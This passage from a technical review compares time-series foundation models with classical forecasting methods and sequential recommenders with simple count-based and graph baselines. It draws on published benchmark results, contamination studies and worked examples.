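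| Group | Series | Seasonal naive | Best classical | Best trained on the group | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 1.080 | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 1.642 | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 0.822 | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.359 | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
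| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 1.142 | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.443 | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.405 | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

The foundation models had the lowest errors on the first five groups, 12% to 28% below the best classical method. Their lead over N-BEATS, which was trained on the group it forecast, was much smaller on weather (5%) and air quality (1%). The foundation models were also fast. AutoARIMA took a median of 3.8 seconds per series, about 200 times as long as Chronos-2.

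Theta came first on electricity, and the best foundation model had about 11% more error. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no significant difference between Theta and the leading foundation models, which they interpret as no evidence of an advantage. The test also covers only 46 series from one country over 48 hours, beginning on New Year's Day, when demand is unusual.

On exchange rates, no method was significantly better than any other, and seasonal naive was within 1% of the best. This fits a long-standing finding that nothing reliably beats a naive forecast of exchange rates. Moghadasi and Ghaderi included the group to check that their test could come out as a draw. Their 29 series are all rates against the euro over the same fortnight, so any move in the euro affects all of them. The test therefore has less information than it would from 29 independent series, and could miss a small advantage.

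Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that every model in the test was published before 1 January 2026, but Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026, so its release date doesn't rule out training on the test period. It probably hadn't seen that period, because its documented real-world training data end in 2023, according to Ebrahim and colleagues. Leaving it out hardly changes the results. The older TimesFM-2.5 scores 0.695 on daily page views and 1.089 on weekly ones, and Chronos-2 has the lowest error of any foundation model in the other five groups.

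### A later date is not a new domain

Moghadasi and Ghaderi expected the foundation models to do best on series with particular properties. They measured how seasonal and how irregular each group of series was, but neither measure explained where the models did best. The gains were largest on Wikipedia page views, which had almost no seasonality at the period they tested, and there were none on exchange rates, which were just as irregular.

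The gains were largest on data that one family of models had trained on heavily. The TimesFM models trained on about 100 billion data points of Wikipedia page views up to late 2023, at hourly, daily, weekly and monthly intervals. The 2026 page views are new but behave much like the old ones. A death or a film release can multiply a page's views tenfold overnight. Moghadasi and Ghaderi argue that a model trained on a decade of page views can anticipate the shape of such a burst, while a method fitted to a few hundred recent values can't. To test whether familiarity explains the gains, they ranked the six foundation models on every series. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models on Wikipedia and only 0.09 places ahead elsewhere. All the models forecast the same series, so the difficulty of a series can't explain the gap. They conclude that using later test data rules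 out memorisation of the test values but not familiarity with the kind of data, and that benchmarks should hold out whole domains as well as dates.

The familiarity effect explains only part of the gain. Chronos-2 also beat the best classical method on Wikipedia page views, by 21% on daily, 26% on weekly and 17% on monthly data. Unless its training data also included many page views, most of the advantage comes from something other than familiarity.

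The foundation models were also overconfident. A forecaster's 80% interval should contain the true value 80% of the time. Averaged over the seven groups, Moirai-2's intervals contained it 71% of the time and Theta's 89%. A hospital or power company that used Moirai-2's intervals to decide how much to keep in reserve would run short more often than it planned.

### US economic series

Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3, which has 330 million parameters, on monthly US economic statistics. They took the 101 series in the FRED-MD database that were complete from 1990 to June 2026, gave each method the 20 years of data up to December 2024, and scored its forecasts for the next 18 months. The table gives the mean MASE for six of the ten methods.

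| Method | Type | January 2025 to June 2026 | November 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | classical | 0.540 | 0.722 |
| TiRex | foundation model | 0.556 | 0.746 |
| Chronos-2 | foundation model | 0.593 | 0.808 |
| Theta | classical | 0.602 | 0.833 |
| TimesFM-3 | foundation model | 0.607 | 0.857 |
| Seasonal naive | baseline | 0.896 | 1.145 |

AutoARIMA had the lowest error, but TimesFM-3 differed significantly only from seasonal naive, which it beat. TimesFM-3's median error was 0.426, close to AutoARIMA's 0.411. A few series raised its mean error, including short-term interest rates, where it projected the 2024 cuts much too far into the future. These results are better evidence of a tie than of a win for AutoARIMA.

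Seasonal naive was a weak baseline here. Many economic series rise steadily, so the value from the same month a year earlier is too low as a forecast. Repeating the value for December 2024 would probably have been harder to beat, but Ebrahim and colleagues don't report that baseline.

They added the later window because Chronos-2 and TiRex came out during 2025, and they state that the window came after the release of every model in the test. TimesFM-3 is again the exception, since it came out two months after the window closed. The evidence that the data are new to it comes from the documented dates of its training data.

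### Series made for the test

Unseen data can also be simulated. Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, with histories of 24 to 200 steps, and tested forecasts of the next 12 steps. They fixed the design and their hypotheses in advance. TimesFM-3 had the lowest mean error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and AutoARIMA in ten. TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times the lowest, while every classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the lowest in at least one combination.

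The classical methods failed worst on short histories. With only two years of monthly data, the automatic methods almost never fitted a seasonal pattern. On data from an exponential smoothing process, which AutoETS is designed to fit, AutoETS had an error of 3.03, against 1.14 for seasonal naive and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. With at least four years of data, the ranking changed. On one strongly seasonal process, AutoARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's, and seasonal naive was more accurate than TimesFM-3 at every length. The comparison favors the classical methods in one respect, because Ebrahim and colleagues gave them the season length but gave TimesFM-3 only the raw values.

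Over longer horizons, TimesFM-3 lost its advantage in the worst case. One simulated process grows and then levels off near 200. When the forecast began after the process had levelled off, TimesFM-3 predicted a fall to 128 over the next 48 steps. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 1.11 for seasonal naive. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 also predicted a decline.

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested even easier cases with SimpleTimeBench, which has 28 kinds of generated series, including straight lines, sine waves and exponential growth. Only 13 of them test simple patterns, because the other 15 are random noise or other processes that no method can forecast well. The foundation models Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto handled many of these 13 but damped exponential growth and pulled their forecasts towards the historical average.

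The models also made little use of leading indicators, other series that reveal the target's future. In one test, the second series was a copy of the target shifted in time, so it already contained the values to predict. On a random walk, Chronos-2's error relative to repeating the last value fell only from 1.02 to 0.98 when it was given this copy. Ghoroghchian and colleagues then tried DLinear on two real datasets. It had 840 parameters and trained in minutes on an ordinary processor. The table gives the MASE with and without the leading indicator.

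| Data | DLinear without | DLinear with | Chronos-2 without | Chronos-2 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware River flow, with a gauge about 14 hours upstream | 8.82 | 6.69 | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| NVIDIA share price, with the future price supplied | 11.29 | 4.29 | 10.56 | 9.90 |

Without the indicator, Chronos-2 beat DLinear on both datasets. With it, the two nearly tied on the river data and DLinear clearly won on the share price. The share price test is artificial, since nobody has the future price, but it shows that Chronos-2 used almost none of the available information. DLinear, the smaller model, had trained on the data and Chronos-2 had not. Further training on series with leading indicators reduced Chronos-2's errors by 17% to 24%, so its architecture can use them to some extent. Further training on all 28 kinds at once brought only small gains.

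### How much contamination could explain

If foundation models lead old benchmarks mainly because they trained on the test data, their scores there mean little. Yang and colleagues estimated how much such training helped Chronos, whose published training files include daily rainfall from one set of US weather stations but not from neighbouring stations in the same network. They took about 300 stretches of 576 days from each set, all from 2010 to 2014, and confirmed value by value that 299 of the 300 from the first set were in the files. They then compared how well four sizes of Chronos predicted the last 64 days of each stretch.

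At every size, the models had a slightly higher loss on records they had seen in training than on records they had not. After an adjustment for how hard each record was to predict, the data were consistent with seeing a record in training lowering the loss by at most 4.8% to 5.2%, or 5.7% if nearby stations counted as one unit. Five models from other families, whose published training data don't list these stations, also had a higher loss on the records the first models had seen. Using these five as a control gave a limit of 5.8%.

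These figures cover only rainfall and Chronos's training loss, which measures the probability the model gives to the true tokens. They do not set a limit on forecasting error in general. The study could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5% or more, and the lower limit depends on the observed difference being in the opposite direction.

Yang and colleagues also continued training the models on data that included copies of series. Moirai's predictions of those series never measurably improved, and the other models needed to see an exact copy between 8 and 80 times before theirs did. In Chronos's original training, the chance of seeing one of the 576-day stretches whole was about 1 in 550. TimesFM was more susceptible because it also improved after seeing near-copies and blends of the series. Other experiments have found larger effects. Yang and colleagues cite one in which Moirai did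 worse on most of the affected datasets after its developers removed the benchmark's own training data. In another, leaving out related series from the same period changed a small transformer's error by about 12%.

They also explain why a model's scores on later and older data are hard to compare. Rainfall recorded from June 2024 was easier to predict than rainfall from the same pool of stations in 2010 to 2014, and this gap was about twice the difference they wanted to measure. A model could therefore score better on later data for reasons unrelated to contamination. The hold-out tests of Moghadasi and Ghaderi and of Ebrahim and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they compare different methods on the same later series. The rainfall result is also compatible with the familiarity effect on Wikipedia, since both sets of stations record American weather and general knowledge of it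 would help equally with both.

### Benchmarks that foundation models lead

GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark with 97 combinations of dataset and forecast length, is one where foundation models lead on average. Honda (2026), in *Don't Learn the Shape*, measured how close a very small model could get. The method, FLAIR, arranges an hourly series as a table with 24 rows and one column per day, and then splits the forecast into two parts:

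forecast for an hour = (predicted total for the day) × (that hour's usual share of the day)

A small regression predicts the day's total, which is then multiplied by each hour's share of demand, averaged over the last two days. If the predicted total is 240 units and the share for 9 a.m. is 5%, the forecast for 9 a.m. is 12 units. For an hourly series this takes 28 numbers. Honda tried eight more sophisticated ways of learning the shares, and none was significantly better than the two-day average.

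Honda scored each method by its MASE relative to seasonal naive. FLAIR scored 0.838, which means about 16% less error than seasonal naive, and PatchTST, a transformer trained on each dataset, scored 0.849. On the 93 combinations with results for Chronos-Bolt, a foundation model with 205 million parameters, Chronos-Bolt scored 0.806 and FLAIR, which uses 28 numbers per series, scored 0.830, a difference of about 3%. FLAIR did better where a single daily or weekly pattern accounted for most of the variation, and worse where there were few past cycles or the pattern drifted. Newer foundation models may have a larger lead. Google reports that TimesFM-3 ranks first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks.

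Foundation models also did well on the M4 competition, although its data date from before 2018 and may have been in their training data. Ebrahim and colleagues scored forecasts for 1,000 of its monthly series relative to a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, where lower is better. TimesFM-3 scored 0.862, ahead of AutoARIMA at 0.891 but behind the four best entries of 2018, which scored 0.831 to 0.849. When each method was given only the last 24 months, TimesFM-3 had a mean absolute scaled error (MASE) of 1.046, compared with 1.175 for AutoARIMA and 1.096 for a combination of three classical methods. This agrees with the simulations, in which the foundation model was most useful for short histories.

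### Demands for harder datasets and compulsory baselines

The nine datasets from 2022 remain in wide use. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking SOTA*, argue that strong daily, weekly and yearly cycles dominate them, so a simple method captures most of what is predictable and new networks differ only slightly in their scores. They want researchers to retire these datasets or add others with sudden breaks, changing volatility and drifting patterns. They also want every paper on a deep network to include classical and simple baselines suited to the data.

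Other work supports the complaint. *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* (2025) estimates the lowest achievable error for each of nine datasets and finds that current models have already reached it on every variable in four of them. *fev-bench* (2025) has 100 tasks from 96 datasets, and 46 of the tasks include additional variables such as the leading indicators that Chronos-2 used poorly. *It's TIME* (2026) groups its test series by the strength of their trend and seasonality, so researchers can see which kinds of series a model forecasts well.

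Simple baselines also need proper configuration. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) varied one design choice at a time, such as whether a model shares its parameters across all series. That choice alone could change which model ranked first, and well-configured small networks matched or beat complex ones. The researchers propose that each paper publish a card listing all such choices.

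However, replacing the old datasets with harder ones could widen the networks' lead over simple models. The old datasets are strongly periodic, and linear models and FLAIR do best on periodic data. Among the groups that Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested, the foundation models gained most on irregular page views, and in the simulations TimesFM-3 was slightly better than the classical methods on series with a sudden break. Testing on new domains would also require developers to say in detail what their models were trained on, and most don't.

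## Recommending the next item to a shopper or viewer

Online shops and video services try to predict what a person will choose next from what they chose before. Researchers usually test models for this task on people and products that also appear in the training data, without trying to make the test sequences unfamiliar, so the results are weak evidence about new kinds of input. They do help show whether a benchmark needs a deep model at all. In 2026, Spotify researchers beat a leading transformer on four of five popular datasets by counting pairs of items. Another group beat a range of networks with a rule that needs no training, though part of its lead probably comes from how poorly those networks were trained. Networks still do clearly better on the largest film dataset and on news.

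### The usual test and its score

Most studies use product reviews that people posted on Amazon between 1996 and 2014. Researchers treat each review as a choice, sort each person's reviews by date and drop people with fewer than five reviews. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023), which introduced a model called TIGER, reports 22,363 people and 12,101 products in the Beauty category, with a median of six reviews per person. The other common source is MovieLens, a website where people rate films. Its histories are much longer, averaging 144 ratings per person in the version with 20 million ratings (ML-20M).

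The usual split is leave-one-out. The last item in each person's history is the test case, the second-to-last is for tuning, and the model trains on the rest. This keeps each person's items in time order, but one person's training items may be more recent than another's test item.

The model ranks the catalogue, and the score depends on the position of the item the person actually chose. With one correct item per person, the formula is:

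NDCG@10 = 1 / log₂(rank + 1) if the rank is 10 or better, otherwise 0

NDCG@10 is an average over all test cases, each of which scores 1 if the right item is ranked first, 0.5 if it is third, 0.29 if it is tenth and 0 if it is lower. If the right item comes first for one person, third for another and outside the top ten for eight more, NDCG@10 is 1.5 / 10 = 0.15. A random ranking of the Beauty catalogue would score about 0.0004. Many studies also report Recall@10, the share of cases with the right item in the top ten.

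### Counting pairs of items

A first-order Markov chain uses only the last item, while a transformer can use the whole history, including combinations of items. For example, someone who buys a camera and then a wetsuit may want an underwater camera case, although few camera buyers or wetsuit buyers do. *Do Sequential Recommendation Benchmarks Really Require Higher-Order Sequence Modelling?* (Petrov, Chandar and colleagues, 2026) tests two models between these extremes, called pairwise probes. A probe makes a separate prediction from each item in the history and adds them up, with more weight on recent items, so it never estimates what follows a camera and a wetsuit together. If a transformer can't beat such a probe, the benchmark provides little evidence that combinations matter.

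Sequential Rules, one of the two probes, is an older method based on counts of which items follow which. The other, the Probabilistic Collaborative Transition Model (PCTM), is new and works in three steps.

1. It counts how often item a came after item b in the training histories. Pairs that are d places apart get a weight γ_d, which shrinks with distance:

   C(b, a) = Σ γ_d × (number of times a came d places after b)

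2. It turns the counts into probabilities and smooths them, so that items never seen after b keep a small chance. Here |I| is the number of items in the catalogue, C(b) is the sum of b's counts, and τ sets the amount of smoothing:

   P(a | b) = (C(b, a) + τ/|I|) / (C(b) + τ)

3. It scores each candidate by a weighted sum of logarithms, with the largest weight w on the most recent item. A further term, with weight λ, can correct for popularity:

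   score(a) = Σ w_j × log P(a | j-th most recent item) + λ × log(popularity of a)

Suppose a shop sells only shampoo, conditioner, soap and combs. One customer bought shampoo, conditioner and a comb, another bought shampoo and conditioner, and a third bought soap and a comb. Neighbouring items get a weight of 1, items two places apart get 0.5, and τ is 4, which adds 1 to every count. A new customer has bought shampoo and then soap.

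| Earlier purchase | Comb, count | Comb, smoothed | Conditioner, count | Conditioner, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soap | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Shampoo | 0.5 | 1.5/6.5 = 0.23 | 2 | 3/6.5 = 0.46 |

With weights of 2/3 on the soap and 1/3 on the shampoo, and no popularity term, the comb scores −1.10 and the conditioner −1.33, so PCTM recommends the comb first and the conditioner second. An unsmoothed first-order chain would give the conditioner zero probability.

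The best amount of smoothing depends heavily on the data. On Beauty, the chosen τ adds about 0.93 to every product's count, so a single observed purchase only doubles an item's probability. On the MovieLens version with one million ratings (ML-1M), where each film has many more ratings, it adds only about 0.04.

### The probes against two transformers

Petrov and colleagues compared the probes with SASRec, a 2018 transformer that many studies use as a baseline, and its successor eSASRec. The original SASRec learns to prefer the right item to one random wrong item, but Petrov and colleagues trained it with sampled softmax, which compares the right item with many wrong ones at once. *eSASRec* (Tikhonovich, Spirina and colleagues, 2025) combined this objective with newer transformer layers and scored 23% higher on Beauty than ActionPiece, a recent generative model. Aleksandr Petrov worked on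 both papers, so the probes and eSASRec don't come from rival teams. The table gives NDCG@10.

| Dataset | First-order chain | SASRec | eSASRec | Sequential Rules | PCTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.0492 | 0.0537 | 0.0524 | 0.0605 | 0.0635 |
| Sports | 0.0251 | 0.0315 | 0.0324 | 0.0371 | 0.0368 |
| Toys | 0.0548 | 0.0575 | 0.0533 | 0.0730 | 0.0738 |
| ML-1M | 0.1240 | 0.1662 | 0.1739 | 0.1505 | 0.1815 |
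| ML-20M | 0.1050 | 0.1806 | 0.1969 | 0.1115 | 0.1431 |

The better probe beats eSASRec by 21.3% on Beauty, 14.8% on Sports, 38.4% on Toys and 4.4% on ML-1M, but trails it by 27.3% on ML-20M. PCTM alone beats eSASRec on the first four datasets, so those wins don't depend on picking the better probe after seeing the results. SASRec is the stronger transformer on Beauty and Toys, where the better probe beats it by 18% and 28%.

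The plain first-order chain trails SASRec on all five datasets, by 5% on Toys and 42% on ML-20M, so these results don't show that the last item is enough. The better probe beats the best of three last-item models by 20% to 46%. Most of the useful information in the Amazon histories seems to lie in the last few items taken one by one. This agrees with earlier work that shuffled histories and classed these datasets as mostly Markov-like.

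The comparison comes from an extended abstract about unfinished work and includes no measure of uncertainty, so the small lead on ML-1M, which has only 6,040 users, may not be reliable. Petrov and colleagues chose settings such as τ separately for each dataset, so the comparison is fair only if the transformers were tuned as much. They do not yet know how much of PCTM's lead comes from smoothing and how much from the way it combines predictions.

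The transformers' win on ML-20M is also hard to interpret. Petrov and colleagues cite researchers who argue that MovieLens histories mostly reflect how the site asks for ratings and which films it shows people, rather than ordinary viewing. A network could therefore score well on ML-20M by learning how the website works.

### A graph rule with no training

Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different rule in *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation*. They surveyed 94 papers on generative recommendation from 2022 to 2026 and report that 86.6% used Amazon review data. (The percentage can't be exact, since 81 papers would be 86.2% and 82 would be 87.2%.) A flaw in these few datasets would affect most of the field's evidence.

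Their rule builds a graph with an arrow from each item to every item that came directly after it in a training history. For a new person, it starts from the last item, or the last two, and collects candidates one, two or three arrows away. It then scores each candidate c against the starting item s:

score(c) = text similarity of s and c + 0.5 × w (direct successors only)

The text similarity compares the two product descriptions, and w is larger for more frequent successors, up to 1. If the conditioner is the shampoo's most frequent successor and their text similarity is 0.8, the conditioner scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, while a product two arrows away with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.9. The rule keeps ten candidates in total, for example seven from the first step, two from the second and one from the third.

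Han and colleagues trained nothing and used the same settings on every dataset. But the text similarities come from Flan-T5-XL, a large pretrained language model, so the rule is more complex than a count table. The results table compares the version with two starting items with SASRec and the strongest of the seven models they tested.

| Dataset | SASRec | Best of seven models | Graph rule | Lead over the best |
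|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.0331 | 0.0436 | 0.0507 | 16% |
| Sports | 0.0183 | 0.0210 | 0.0290 | 38% |
| Toys | 0.0423 | 0.0532 | 0.0625 | 17% |
| CDs | 0.0233 | 0.0301 | 0.0434 | 44% |

"Shortcut-solvable" in the title is a strong term for these results. On Beauty, the rule puts the right item in its top ten for only 7.85% of people. The Amazon tests are hard for every method, and the rule just does less badly than the others in the study.

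Han and colleagues call the rule competitive on ten of 14 datasets, meaning it came first or second. It came first on five (the four Amazon sets and purchases from the clothing retailer H&M). On some of the other five it was a distant second. For example, on a set of children's books it scored 0.125, while LETTER, a generative model that builds on TIGER's approach, scored 0.161.

### Three shortcuts in the data

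Han and colleagues trace the rule's success to three properties of the datasets, which they call shortcut structures. The first is low branching, meaning each item has few different successors, so the graph leaves few candidates. The average Beauty product has 9.5 successors in a catalogue of 12,101. The second is feature-smooth transitions, meaning people tend to choose items with similar descriptions in a row, so text similarity ranks the candidates well. The third is that long histories add little. When they cut SASRec's input to the last item, its score on Beauty barely changed (0.0333 against 0.0331).

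The table shows the first two properties for seven datasets, along with the better version of the rule and the best network.

| Dataset | Average number of successors | Text similarity alone | Graph rule | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Toys | 8.6 | 0.0501 | 0.0625 | 0.0532 |
| Amazon CDs | 12.6 | 0.0075 | 0.0434 | 0.0301 |
| H&M clothing | 186.5 | 0.0333 | 0.0870 | 0.0617 |
| Steam games | 116.8 | 0.1340 | 0.1495 | 0.1642 |
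| Yelp businesses | 11.0 | 0.0003 | 0.0098 | 0.0154 |
| MovieLens, ML-1M | 78.7 | 0.0299 | 0.0939 | 0.1421 |
| MIND news | 20.7 | 0.0014 | 0.0551 | 0.1387 |

The explanation fits some datasets better than others. Toys has few successors and similar neighbours, and the rule wins. Yelp also has few successors, but their descriptions don't help, and the rule loses. CDs has almost the same profile as Yelp, yet the rule wins there by 44%. Han and colleagues suggest that text similarity becomes useful on CDs once the graph has narrowed the choice. That may be right, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the scores. A stronger test would be to predict the winner on new datasets from these statistics alone.

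The third property has the weakest support on the Amazon data. A poorly trained network may gain little from a long history even when the history is useful, and the pairwise probes did clearly better on Amazon when they used several past items. The evidence is better for MovieLens and MIND, where SASRec and HSTU, a network designed for commercial services, did much better with full histories than with one item. The networks also beat the rule when the right item was more than three arrows from the last one.

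### SASRec's score in three studies

SASRec's scores in other studies suggest that Han and colleagues are only partly right that "the issue is not that current baselines are weak". In *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained SASRec to pick the right item out of the entire catalogue. The table adds their figures.

| Dataset | SASRec, Han and colleagues | SASRec, Ding and colleagues | SASRec, Petrov and colleagues | Graph rule |
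|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.0331 | 0.0436 | 0.0537 | 0.0507 |
| Sports | 0.0183 | 0.0253 | 0.0315 | 0.0290 |
| Toys | 0.0423 | not tested | 0.0575 | 0.0625 |

These figures are comparable only if the data and splits match, and they appear to. All three studies use leave-one-out on the same Amazon collection. According to haoyuhan1's *GraphRec*, the code page for the graph rule, its splits come from the toolkit behind *Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2025), which reuses the splits from an earlier paper, P5. *HASTE* (2026) lists 12,101 products in the P5 version of Beauty, the same number as Han and colleagues. The data of Han and colleagues also match those of Ding and colleagues on a more specific measure. In both, the right item had directly followed the last one somewhere in training for 8.6% of Beauty test cases and 5.1% of Sports test cases.

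The link to Petrov and colleagues is less direct. They use the eSASRec splits, which follow the *S^3-Rec* (2020) setup, with the same Amazon categories and held-out item. The published SASRec score for that setup is 0.032 on Beauty, close to the 0.0331 of Han and colleagues, but SASRec with sampled softmax reached 0.053 in the eSASRec experiments. Han and colleagues followed the original papers' settings, so they probably reproduced the old recipe correctly, and that recipe is weak.

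The graph rule still beats Ding and colleagues' SASRec by 16% on Beauty, but its lead on Sports falls from 38% to 15%. It loses to Petrov and colleagues' SASRec on both datasets, though it still leads by 9% on Toys. PCTM beats the best SASRec on all three, so the probes are stronger evidence for simple baselines on Amazon data than the graph rule is.

The training objective may not explain the whole gap between the studies. Petrov and colleagues also trained a last-item model with the old SASRec objective, and it scored 0.0481 on Beauty. A similar model scored 0.0374 in the earlier study by Han and colleagues. One possible reason for the higher score is that Petrov and colleagues included each person's second-to-last item in the final training run, but they don't say whether they did.

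### Popular items and tests split by date

Leave-one-out testing lets a model train on purchases made after the ones it is tested on, which a real service can't do. *Time to Split* (2025) compares ways of splitting recommendation data and finds that the choice of split can change which model ranks first. Tikhonovich and colleagues therefore used a single cut-off date for all users in their main experiments. One of their baselines recommends whatever was most popular in the last seven days of the training data. The table gives NDCG@10 on film ratings, a video service (Kion) and beer reviews.

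| Dataset | Most popular | SASRec, original training | eSASRec | HSTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-20M | 0.1671 | 0.1192 | 0.1563 | 0.1872 |
| Kion | 0.1420 | 0.1389 | 0.1657 | 0.1694 |
| BeerAdvocate | 0.0575 | 0.0222 | 0.0650 | 0.0473 |

The popularity list beats the original SASRec on all three datasets. It also beats eSASRec on ML-20M and HSTU on BeerAdvocate, but at least one network does better than the list on each dataset. The list recommends only 0.6% of the films in ML-20M, compared with 8.9% for eSASRec, so a service that used it would never show people most of its catalogue.

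Han and colleagues also repeated part of their study with the data split at a cut-off date. The graph rule had the highest Recall@10 on five of six datasets, and networks again scored higher on ML-1M. On Beauty, the rule's Recall@10 fell from 7.85% to 3.34%, so the date split was much harder.

### Transitions seen in training and transitions that are new

None of these averages separates test cases that a model could answer from memory from those it couldn't. Ding and colleagues separated the two for SASRec and TIGER on seven datasets. SASRec gives each item its own ID. TIGER turns each item's text into a short code, so that similar items have codes that begin the same way, and predicts the next item by generating its code.

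A test case is memorisable if the right item directly followed the user's last item in some training history. Other cases are linked if a model could work out a connection between the two items, for example because they occurred in the reverse order or because two known transitions join them through a third item. The table gives NDCG@10 for memorisable and linked cases. The remaining cases, 1% to 12% of each dataset, were close to hopeless for both models.

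| Dataset | Memorisable share | SASRec, memorisable | TIGER, memorisable | SASRec, linked | TIGER, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 5.1% | 0.282 | 0.166 | 0.0128 | 0.0179 |
| Beauty | 8.6% | 0.379 | 0.246 | 0.0134 | 0.0210 |
| Science | 4.0% | 0.245 | 0.235 | 0.0132 | 0.0177 |
| Music | 6.9% | 0.197 | 0.202 | 0.0173 | 0.0205 |
| Office | 4.4% | 0.241 | 0.272 | 0.0097 | 0.0154 |
| Steam | 37.4% | 0.386 | 0.389 | 0.0133 | 0.0157 |
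| Yelp | 4.2% | 0.249 | 0.140 | 0.0233 | 0.0213 |

SASRec does better than TIGER on the memorisable cases in four datasets, by large margins in three of them. TIGER does better on the linked cases in six datasets, but SASRec is ahead on those cases in Yelp, although Ding and colleagues describe TIGER's advantage there as consistent across datasets.

About three-quarters of SASRec's overall score on Beauty comes from the 8.6% of cases that can be memorised (0.086 × 0.379 = 0.033 of 0.0436). Those cases account for only 55% of TIGER's score. SASRec scores higher overall, although TIGER is better on the linked cases, which make up 81% of the test.

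TIGER's advantage on new transitions may itself be a form of memorisation. For more than 99% of test cases, the training data contain a transition between items whose codes start the same way as those of the test items, so TIGER can apply what it learned about one shampoo to another. When Ding and colleagues made the codes coarser, so that more items shared parts of them, scores rose by about 10% on linked cases and fell by about 8% on memorisable cases.

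The study includes no count-based model, so it doesn't show how well a simple baseline would perform on each group. Outside the memorisable cases, an unsmoothed first-order chain has no counts to support the correct item. PCTM can predict the next item in some linked cases because it counts pairs of items several places apart.

Large language models also rely on familiar item-to-item transitions when recommending products. In *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation*, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, to recommend Amazon products. For each person, they listed up to 50 items that had most often come directly after any item in that person's history. More of the language model's top five recommendations came from this list than TIGER's did. In five of six comparisons, its gain over TIGER was larger for people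 whose next item was on the list. A copy of the network without pretraining relied on the list much less, so pretraining on general text did not reduce the model's dependence on familiar transitions. Training the model to name related products as well raised its Recall@5 on the Sports dataset by 50% for people whose next item was not on the list and by 17% for the rest.

### Repeated links in changing networks

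A related task is to predict the next link in a network that changes over time, such as who will follow whom on a social network. The easy cases are links that have occurred before. EdgeBank, a baseline with no learned parameters, stores every past link and predicts that each will occur again. It competes with neural networks on standard datasets.

In *TGB-Seq Benchmark*, Yi, Peng and colleagues (2025) scored eight temporal graph networks, which are built for this task, separately on repeated and new links. Scores on repeated links were up to eight times as high as on new ones. They then assembled eight datasets with few repeats. Six have none, and in the other two, repeats make up 17% of the links (Taobao, a shopping site) and 25% (Yelp). Every person and item in the test also appears in training, so a new link is a new pairing of a person and an item that the model has already seen.

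The models ranked the true destination against 100 random ones. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the true destination always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. SGNN-HN, the last model in the table, is a network built for recommendation.

| Model | Wikipedia | Reddit | Google reviews | ML-20M | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAWN | 0.882 | 0.873 | 0.183 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
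| TGN | 0.812 | 0.798 | 0.541 | 0.240 | 0.698 |
| SGNN-HN | 0.838 | 0.890 | 0.629 | 0.331 | 0.693 |

CAWN is the best model on Wikipedia, an older dataset with many repeats, but among the worst on Google reviews, which have none. SGNN-HN leads on three of the four recommendation datasets and is level with the best on Yelp. The leaderboard on repetitive data was therefore a poor guide to performance on new links, though a different network did better here, not a simple baseline.

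Yi and colleagues also built a very simple test. Half of the users choose items 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, and the other half choose items 5 to 9 at the same times. After a user's first four choices, the model has to decide between item 4 and item 9. The temporal graph networks scored 50% to 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Their only information about the items was the times of the choices, which are identical in both groups. SGNN-HN scored 100%. A first-order Markov chain would too, since only item 4 follows item 3, but Yi and colleagues didn't include one.

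Yu and Ha (2026), in *Where Does Neural Advantage Arise in Continuous-Time Dynamic Graph Prediction?*, looked for cases where a neural network is worth using. They built a predictor from a few explicit rules, such as whether two parties have met before, how recently, and what usually follows their last contact. The rules have learned weights, so the predictor is more than a table of counts. On four datasets, it recovered much of the performance of strong networks. The networks' remaining advantage was mostly in cases where the true and false candidates looked alike under the rules. When Yu and Ha let one rule's weight depend on another, the predictor got 55% to 73% of those cases right. Any change to a model will fix some of its old mistakes, but overall accuracy also rose on all four datasets.

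## How an average score hides a loss on new sequences

In movement prediction, RNA folding and cell biology, some networks that led on a full test set did worse than a simpler model on the least familiar cases. A leaderboard reports only the full-test score, so its readers can't see this loss. Whether the loss matters depends on how often unfamiliar cases come up in use, and a little algebra gives the share of unfamiliar cases above which the simpler model is the better choice.

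### The score as a weighted average

Sort the test cases into groups, or strata, such as bins of overlap with the training data. If group k holds a share w_k of the cases and a model scores a_k on it, then

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K

where the weights add up to 1. This holds for any score that averages over cases, including ACC@5 and NDCG@10. The a's depend on the model, but the w's depend only on how someone assembled the test set. A model that gets 90% of familiar cases and 10% of new ones right scores 82% if a tenth of the cases are new, and 50% if half are.

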